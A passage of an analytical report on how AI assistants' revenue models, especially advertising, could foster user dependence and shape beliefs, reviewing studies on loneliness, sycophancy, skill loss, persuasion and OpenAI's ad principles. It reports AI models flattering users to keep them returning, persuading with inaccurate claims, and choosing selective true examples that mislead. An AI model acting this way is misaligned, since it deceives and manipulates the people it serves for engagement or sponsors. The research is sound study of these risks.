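| Loss of skill or judgement | They do worse alone than if they had never used it | Compare their unaided work with that of similar people who had no assistant |

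All of these except ordinary reliance are forms of dependence, and any of the three can occur alone. For example, a student can fall behind in algebra without feeling any attachment to the assistant that does the homework.

People who use a calculator are probably slower at long division than they would otherwise be, but few have reason to mind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Who's in Charge?* about satellite navigation, which has replaced steering by the stars. In their view, losing a skill takes away a person's power over their own life only if they need that skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. An accountant who has forgotten long division has lost little if they still notice an impossible total, whereas a pupil who can't notice one has to accept whatever the calculator shows. A driver who always follows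 a navigation app may never learn the streets of their own city, but many people would knowingly accept that.

Patients rely on doctors more heavily, since they can seldom check the advice and need a prescription to get many drugs. Sharma and colleagues see a potential for harm in this reliance, which medical training and ethics exist to limit. If doctors took a commission on each prescription, their patients would be much less safe, even though they relied on doctors no more than before. Commissions would have the same effect on the users of an AI assistant.

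Talking to an assistant every evening is harder to classify. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, a pleasant routine counts as mild attachment. Attachment becomes moderate when the assistant starts to replace relationships with people, and severe when someone no longer knows who they are without it. By that standard, how a person reacts when they can't have the conversation is better evidence of dependence than the fact that they have it every night.

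### Loneliness and everyday use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. But every group used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes.

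People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. The effect of voice is also hard to interpret. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. At equal usage, the voice group scored lower on emotional dependence than the text group, but that comparison leaves out any harm from the longer conversations.

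Most participants scored near the bottom of the dependence scale, but averages can hide serious problems among a few people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

In a more recent experiment, described in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants, for two weeks in one random group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks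 after the block ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

The evidence for this effect is not strong. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and people's emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude many of the most dependent people. Of those who finished the two weeks, 81% kept to the ban, so most of them could stop when paid to. If the loneliness result holds up, ordinary reliance can harm people socially even without dependence, because asking an assistant for something like a recipe can replace a call to a relative.

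Results for AI companions are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the character-chat app Character.AI twice, links sustained companionship to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being. This is a correlation, because the users had chosen their companions themselves.

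### Warmth, flattery and the wish to return

Companies can choose how friendly to make an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of that choice on 2,028 British adults. They identified a pattern in the internal calculations of one of Meta's open-weight models that accompanies warm, relationship-seeking replies. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the model, ranging from colder to warmer. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

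The researchers looked for a split between liking and wanting, which psychologists associate with addiction. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health.

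About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the method sorted everyone into one of four groups by the direction of those two trends, however slight. The difference between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below that peak.

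Training on users' ratings can encourage flattery, which also makes people want to return. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved. Those whose model took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

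Across the experiments that measured it, people also rated their likelihood of returning about 13% higher for the flattering model than for the other model, which disapproved of what they had done. Some of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism. People gave these ratings on a seven-point scale after a single exchange, so the result doesn't mean 13% more visits.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks and compared users of a flattering AI model with users of a neutral one. The flattering model's users became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI, relative to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent as much time with other people as before. In a separate test, 500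 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging models without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. This suggests that a company that gave people the assistant they preferred would make many of them slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

### Practice and skill

The effect on learning depends heavily on how people use the assistant. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in which those who practised maths with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that guided students through the problems largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

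*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect among adults. In its second experiment, 585 people worked on fractions, some with an assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. People who had just lost the assistant solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for people who never had it. The group that lost the assistant also skipped more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

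Most people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, although all the groups had started with similar scores. The experiment took about 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people who asked for answers had probably missed some practice, or some of the effort of getting started, rather than lost a skill.

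Assistants can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. But the same paper reports that professional software engineers scored 17% lower on a quiz about a new programming library after learning it with AI. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show that people lose established skills permanently.

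Price may also matter. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied what it cost people to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. The study randomized the cost but not who asked, so they may have done worse because weaker solvers asked more. Still, free access to an assistant, whether paid for by advertising or by investors, could reduce practice whatever the assistant's design.

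### Signs of dependence in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues used AI models to grade 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Each problem appeared in severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, at 0.076%. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

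Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back to say the message hadn't sounded like them. In the most severe cases of reliance, people asked for instructions on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind.

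A single conversation can't show whether someone could stop using the assistant, or how well they made decisions before they had it. The AI grader's ratings were within one step of human graders' ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale, a one-step error can still mean confusing moderate with severe. Claude carries no ads, so advertising inside the assistant did not cause these patterns.

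### Why dependence pays under any revenue model

A company gains from a person's dependence only if that person keeps using its assistant. Someone who can no longer write a letter unaided needs an assistant, but any good one will do. Switching costs, meaning the money, time and trouble of moving to a rival, tie people to a particular company. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites economic research on an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which companies first compete for customers and then profit from those who would find it hard to leave.

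Suppose a rival assistant is just as good, but switching means explaining years of projects, preferences and health problems again, which the user would pay $60 to avoid. A user who expects to need an assistant for another year will stay unless the current one becomes more than $5 a month worse. A subscription company can exploit this by raising its price by up to $5 a month. A company with a free assistant would have to exploit it by showing more ads or making recommendations that suit sponsors. If users could export their history, and this reduced the $60 to $12, they would leave once the service became more than $1 a month worse.

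*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving an assistant also becomes emotionally harder when its memory holds intimate disclosures. So far, experiments give little support to the idea that memory itself creates attachment. Memory had mostly no effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Those whose assistant remembered earlier conversations did not feel closer to it or accept more impossible suggestions. However, the rate at which they revealed personal details grew faster, which would make it harder to switch assistants later. In the short term, people seem to stay with an assistant that remembers them more because it is convenient than because they feel affection for it.

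Lock-in may also be weak now. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 mostly tech-savvy people and found that only 17.6% used just one assistant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents could do much of the work of switching for users. But an agent can't move a user's history if the old company won't release it, so *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) is right to treat data portability as important.

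How much a company gains from compulsive use depends on how it charges. Suppose a person goes from 300 to 1,500 messages a month, and each answer costs the company 0.4 cents, as in the earlier examples.

| How the company charges (illustrative) | Change in monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −$4.80 |
| Ads that bring in 0.6 cents per message | +$2.40 |
| 1 cent per message | +$7.20 |

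At $20 a month, the subscription company still gains overall if the heavier use raises the chance of renewal from 90% to 93%. A company that charges by the message gains even more from compulsive use than one funded by advertising, though the charge also gives the user a reason to stop.

Advertising rewards extra use by people who will never pay for the assistant. It also makes dependence on the assistant's shopping advice especially valuable, because someone who has stopped comparing products and buys whatever it suggests is worth more to advertisers than someone who checks other websites. Emotional reliance may be worth less to advertisers but more to a subscription company, because an attached customer is unlikely to cancel.

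### Testing whether advertising makes dependence worse

None of these studies compares dependence across revenue models. The trials varied access, warmth, flattery, memory or the cost of help. Comparing ChatGPT's users with Claude's wouldn't isolate the effect of revenue, because the AI models and the people who choose them also differ.

A company could start by withholding ads from a random group of free users, as Facebook has done since 2013, while giving them the same model and message limits as other free users. That would show whether seeing ads changes people's habits but, like Facebook's experiment, would miss any effect of advertising on the assistant's design.

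To measure that effect, developers would need to tune two versions of the same model, selecting updates to one by ad revenue and updates to the other by subscription renewals. Researchers would then randomly assign people to a version without telling them which one they had, and show both groups the same ads or none. Comparing both groups with a third that had no assistant would show whether either version did harm.

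The trial would have to last for months, since attachment and lost skill take time to develop. It would also need more than questionnaires. Researchers could test how well people work without the assistant before and after the trial, offer usage limits to see who wanted them, and pay people to stop for a week to see who couldn't. They would also have to follow up with people who quit, or the results would describe only those who stayed.

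A trial could easily miss an effect as small as the 0.10 standard deviations in the loneliness experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between the two versions, it would need about 1,570 people to finish in each group, which means recruiting nearly 2,000 per group if a fifth dropped out. That is a small number for a company with a billion users, but outside researchers couldn't run the trial without such a company's help, because only the company can tune its model on real revenue.

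## How assistants change what people believe, and where advertisers' money could enter

An assistant can change a person's beliefs in one conversation, whether or not the person depends on it. Suppose someone asks two assistants whether an artificial sweetener is safe, and four good studies have found harm while four have found none. Both assistants give true answers, but the first describes all eight studies, while the second describes only the four that found no harm, because its company sells advertising to the sweetener's maker.

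Suppose also that a study would find harm 60% of the time if the sweetener were harmful and 20% of the time, by chance, if it were harmless. Someone who starts out undecided and reasons correctly would reach these conclusions:

| What the person hears about | Chance that the sweetener is harmful |
|---|---|
| All eight studies | 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁴ / (0.6⁴ × 0.4⁴ + 0.2⁴ × 0.8⁴) = 84% |
| The four reassuring studies, which the person assumes are typical | 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.8⁴) = 6% |

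Both assistants persuade, which means changing someone's beliefs or attitudes by communicating with them. Both also frame the subject by choosing what to mention, what to emphasise and how to word it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that no assistant can avoid framing, since it has to choose some examples and arguments over others. Only the second assistant manipulates, which here means changing a belief by a method that would stop working if the person knew about it. Someone who knew that it had left out unfavourable studies would find the four it mentioned much less reassuring.

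Homogenisation of opinion means that people's views become more alike. An assistant could cause it by giving millions of people the same answer, whether the belief it spreads is well founded or mistaken.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how selective but true examples affect people. They asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. After each guess, an AI model supplied another set of numbers. When the sets were unrelated to the guess, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the model chose sets that fitted the guess, only 8.4% did. GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to choose did no better, at 5.9%, and its users became more confident in their wrong answers. The experiment shows that an assistant can mislead people without saying anything false, though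 a five-minute number game matters less to them than their health.

### How far a conversation can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive ordinary model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted their ratings by 11.8 points relative to a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

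Facts, or claims that looked like facts, were the most persuasive. Models told to concentrate on information moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o concentrated on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

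The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

A company could also train for persuasion directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used much the same method as Chai, but their reward model picked whichever of at least 12 drafts was most likely to change the person's mind. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-weight models and made a small one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI doesn't require a great deal of compute.

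*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before three national elections. The last column compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

| Election | Participants | Shift among the candidate's opponents, on a 100-point scale | Extra people per 100 who said they would vote for the candidate |
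|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, about 2 towards Trump | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

Waldron's article gives the shift towards Trump as 1.5 points, while *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, published by Science in Poland, gives it as 2.3. Forbidding the Polish chatbots to use facts cut their effect by 78%. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

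The American effects were up to four times those of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020, though this compares different studies from different years. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a direct test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video.

AI models seem to be better than people at arguing by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted people's views by 4.6 points more. The models lost this advantage when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which again suggests that the volume of claims matters most. People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation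 had almost no relationship to whether people felt that the other side had lied.

Assistants can also change what people do. In the same research, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political actions, including signing real petitions, in experiments with 14,779 British adults.

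### How long the effects last, and who has these conversations

Most of the effect fades. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of it remained after a month in the American election experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still a large lasting effect for one conversation. People may talk to an assistant every day for years, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

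The experiments also took place under conditions rare in ordinary life. Researchers paid people to take part, and the conversations in the contest with the debaters typically lasted 14 minutes. In the election experiments, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Outside a survey, people could close the app and would also hear from the other side.

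People rarely use assistants for political debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' messages on political subjects were for looking up information, writing or working with documents. The persuasion experiments are therefore a better guide to what a company could do on purpose than to what assistants do now. Someone who only wants help with a letter may be less on guard than someone who has agreed to a debate.

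### Writing with an assistant

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the views they reported afterwards.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this with two more experiments on a total of 2,582 people. As participants wrote a short essay, the assistant offered to finish their sentences with phrases that favoured one side. Their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that even the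 roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words shifted towards its view. Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people with AI help considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

In the writing experiments, warning people about the bias made no difference. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning did help when an AI argued with people openly. People may find it easier to resist an open argument than a suggested ending to their own sentence. The writing experiments measured only immediate effects, so the change could fade as quickly as the others did.

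Assistants can also narrow what people write even when nobody has designed them to favour a view. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments, including one in which different people's essays became more alike when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, and another in which access to AI ideas made individual stories better but more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra GPT-4 essay. Writing converges even when people use models from different developers, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), so a choice of companies may not help much.

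These studies are much better evidence about style and ideas than about opinions. An analysis of 880,000 texts, also summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that AI made the writing more uniform but left its core content the same. Similarity is also hard to measure. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that a common similarity score partly reflects text length.

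### Four routes from ad revenue to belief

Advertising could influence beliefs through an assistant in at least four ways.

| Route | What would have to be true | Observed in an assistant? | Evidence that advertising would have this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid persuasion on public questions | A company sells influence over its answers, or lets campaigns sponsor conversations | No known case | Strong evidence that it could work, none that anyone does it |
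| Avoiding subjects that deter advertisers | Advertisers object to a subject, and the company changes its answers instead of moving the ads | No known case | Weak, and mostly from other media |
| Agreement that keeps users returning | Agreement brings people back, and ad revenue makes their return more valuable | Yes, but before the assistant had ads | Moderate |
| Targeting built from intimate conversations | What people confide makes ads better at changing their beliefs | Companies use conversations to choose ads, but nobody has shown an effect on beliefs | Weak |

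**Paid persuasion.** Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether a model might slant a political answer in favour of a party that had paid. The essay raises this as a danger but gives no example. The commercial experiments suggest that a company could do this with a few sentences of instructions, though doing so in ChatGPT would break OpenAI's promise of answer independence.

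OpenAI's Sponsored Agents would allow more open persuasion. If the company accepted campaign groups as sponsors, an industry fighting a sugar tax could argue its case in conversation without touching ChatGPT's own replies. With a clear label and honest claims, this would be persuasion but not manipulation. Few people would start the conversation, however. Suppose a million voters see such an ad a month before an election, 1% click it, 2% of those change their minds about how to vote, and a third of that effect lasts until the election. The ad would change about 67 votes. If ChatGPT's ordinary answers were as persuasive and reached all million voters, they would change about 6,700. An answer to a simple question would probably persuade less than a long argument, but hidden influence over answers would still be worth far more to a campaign than an ad.

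**Avoiding subjects.** An advertiser that dislikes a newspaper article may have to pull its ads from the whole paper. An assistant's owner can leave the ad out of one conversation and answer as usual, so the owner has less reason to change what the assistant tells people. The owner still has some reason to shorten the answer, because an answer without an ad costs money and a shorter one costs less. The motive to change an answer is stronger when the facts concern a large sponsor's product, as in Brin and Page's example of phones that distract drivers.

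A company that did this would be hard to catch. Assistants already give cautious answers on some subjects for legal or safety reasons, and a user can't tell from a bland reply why the assistant was cautious.

The evidence on agreement comes from the settings most like a real assistant. Batista and Griffiths describe an experiment in which brief conversations with an agreeable model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while people rated its answers as better. Before OpenAI had ads, the flattering version of GPT-4o won the company's tests partly because users came back more often. Advertising therefore didn't create the motive to make assistants agreeable, but it could strengthen it.

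An agreeable assistant would push opinions apart, since it supports whatever each user already thinks. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) offers a small piece of evidence. The researchers put political statements into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers varied with the politics it had inferred. Some of this variation may be ordinary personalisation, and the test was done before ChatGPT had ads. Still, users who never asked for a conservative or liberal answer might not realise they were getting one.

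**Targeting.** Meta already uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads, and OpenAI matches ads to conversations. It is much less clear whether this makes ads better at changing beliefs. Across the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, giving a model personal information added only 0.43 points to its effect, and no method added more than one point. In Poland, removing personalisation had no significant effect on people's stated vote. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

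*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* offers some evidence on the other side. People rated AI messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give slightly more to politicians who used them. None of these experiments used anything like the record that worried Hitzig, which held years of messages about illness, marriage and faith. The researchers also chose the subject and the timing. An advertiser could gain more from knowing when someone is frightened or lonely than from knowing how to word the message, and these experiments didn't test that.

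### When an assistant corrects a false belief

The same abilities can make people better informed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI model. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for it |
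|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Truth had no clear advantage over falsehood on average until the researchers instructed the model to be truthful. That one instruction removed about two-thirds of the model's power to mislead and left most of its power to correct. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, people in the first two experiments ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

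Advertising could make assistants worse at correcting misconceptions by reducing people's trust in them. The nearest evidence concerns political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read that the model was biased against their party and saw a picture of Sam Altman with a politician from the other party. This warning reduced the correction's effect on beliefs by 28%. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 22% completely changed their minds with the warning, compared with 34% without it.

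A label saying that an assistant carries ads is much milder than that warning, and OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected trust. If ads did reduce trust as much as the warning did, nearly three-quarters of the correction would still remain. The loss could be larger when the ad contradicts the answer, since someone who has just read that detox teas don't work may wonder why an ad for one appears below.

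Ad revenue could also make a company less interested in correcting people, because correction is less pleasant than agreement. Costello and colleagues found that people rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy theory, and considered it more collaborative and informative. A company that chose between versions of its assistant by ratings or return visits might therefore pick one that corrects people less often. A subscription company that relied on the same measures could make the same mistake. Nobody has compared how well assistants correct false beliefs with and without ads.

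### Owners and governments

Whoever controls an assistant can influence its answers for reasons unrelated to advertising. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that suppliers could give one side an advantage in a political contest by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for, even if both sides had equal access. An owner with strong political views might give up revenue to do this, and could do it just as easily with an ad-free assistant.

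Governments can also put pressure on developers. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". A developer that wants federal contracts but doesn't want to maintain separate models for other customers has a reason to change what its assistant tells everyone. Research has found a left-wing slant in some models' answers on American politics, so a change could make those answers more balanced or replace one bias with another.

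## Whether promises to keep ads apart hold, and what could enforce them

On 16 January 2026, before it had sold any ads, OpenAI published five principles meant to keep advertisers from shaping ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement makes these promises:

- Mission alignment: advertising supports the company's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
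- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

The announcement also said that ads would not appear near topics like health, mental health or politics. That rule was not one of the five principles and applied only "during our test".

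### What OpenAI has changed since January

| Change | Principle concerned | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers can bid for results, such as sales | Long-term value | Respects the text |
| OpenAI tracks purchases on advertisers' websites | Conversation privacy, choice and control | Stretches it |
| Advertisers can upload lists of customers to target | Choice and control | Stretches it |
| Past chats help to choose ads | Choice and control | Respects it, if users can switch this off |
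| Ads are larger, and some appear while ChatGPT makes an image | Answer independence | Respects it |
| OpenAI plans "more native" ads | Answer independence | Would break it if ads entered the answer |
| Some health and finance companies can advertise | None | Loosens the rules for the test |

The principles don't mention how advertisers pay, so bidding for sales is consistent with them, but it does change which ads people see. At launch, OpenAI promised to put the most relevant ad first. It now says on a help page that it ranks ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and outcomes matter mainly to the advertiser.

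OpenAI learns about the outcomes of ads partly through tracking pixels, small pieces of code that report what visitors do on a website. Advertisers put them on product and checkout pages, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. The privacy principle covers information going from OpenAI to advertisers, whereas pixels send information from advertisers' websites to OpenAI. Users who read in January that their conversations would stay private probably didn't expect OpenAI to collect records of their shopping.

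A click on an ad can also reveal something about a conversation. If a clinic asks for its ad to appear in chats about hair loss, it can guess that anyone who clicks was discussing hair loss, even though OpenAI has shared no messages. OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting, which would make such guesses less precise.

A shop can upload a list of its customers' email addresses so that its ads reach or avoid those people. A user can clear the ad data that OpenAI holds, but the shop still has the address and could upload it again. Digiday expects companies to be able to target "lookalike" audiences later, which are people who resemble their existing customers.

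OpenAI has also been stricter about the role it gives advertising partners. Many websites sell ads through real-time bidding, which sends details about each visitor to many possible buyers. OpenAI's partners supply only budgets, bids and ads, and OpenAI decides where the ads go, as its executives explained in The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026). Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* predicts that keeping conversations private will get harder as advertisers increasingly pay for results.

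OpenAI's January announcement described ads based on the current conversation, but its launch statement 24 days later added past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Users can turn this off, and in at least some places OpenAI asks permission first, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

The plans for native ads are the clearest threat to the wording. A native ad takes the form of the material around it, like a sponsored article in a newspaper. In the same interview, OpenAI's head of monetisation, Asad Awan, said the company wanted its ads to be "very native", and OpenAI's August statement used similar language. So far, the ads have stayed outside the answer. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, also forbid advertisers from imitating ChatGPT's appearance or voice in ways that could make an ad look like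 part of the product. But that rule applies to advertisers and doesn't stop OpenAI from designing a new format itself.

OpenAI's launch statement repeats all five headings from its January principles, but the text under "Long-term value" is about relevant ads and omits the promise not to optimise for time spent. The promise is now less prominent, but OpenAI hasn't withdrawn it, since the statement refers readers back to the January principles. The original promise did not cover return visits.

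The biggest retreat has been on sensitive subjects. OpenAI changed its rules on what companies could advertise four times between March and mid-August, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. By November, approved American companies could advertise dietary supplements, medical tests, credit cards and personal loans. The November rules still keep ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user or someone close to them. But they appear to allow ads beside a general question about vitamins, where the January rule would have barred them.

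Other restrictions remain strong. OpenAI bans political advertising, including campaigns about taxes, so an industry could not currently use a Sponsored Agent to argue against a sugar tax. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. If it detects those conversations reliably, it earns nothing directly from ads in them.

Nothing OpenAI has announced therefore breaks any of the five principles, though outsiders can't check most of them. This fits Hitzig's prediction that the first ads would comply. Battelle, a technology writer, pointed out the day after launch that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways of buying ads. He compared the modest first ads to those of early Google and Facebook.

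### Newspapers and their advertisers

Newspapers have long promised that advertisers don't influence their reporting. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), the economists Reuter and Zitzewitz tested this by studying mutual fund recommendations. Three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised more, even after the researchers adjusted for the funds' characteristics. They found no such link in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal.

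The magazines' readers seem to have lost little. Recommendations brought money into the funds, which then performed about as well as those the magazines would probably have recommended without the bias. As with the sponsored books in the chatbot experiment, advertising changed what people chose without clearly making their choices worse.

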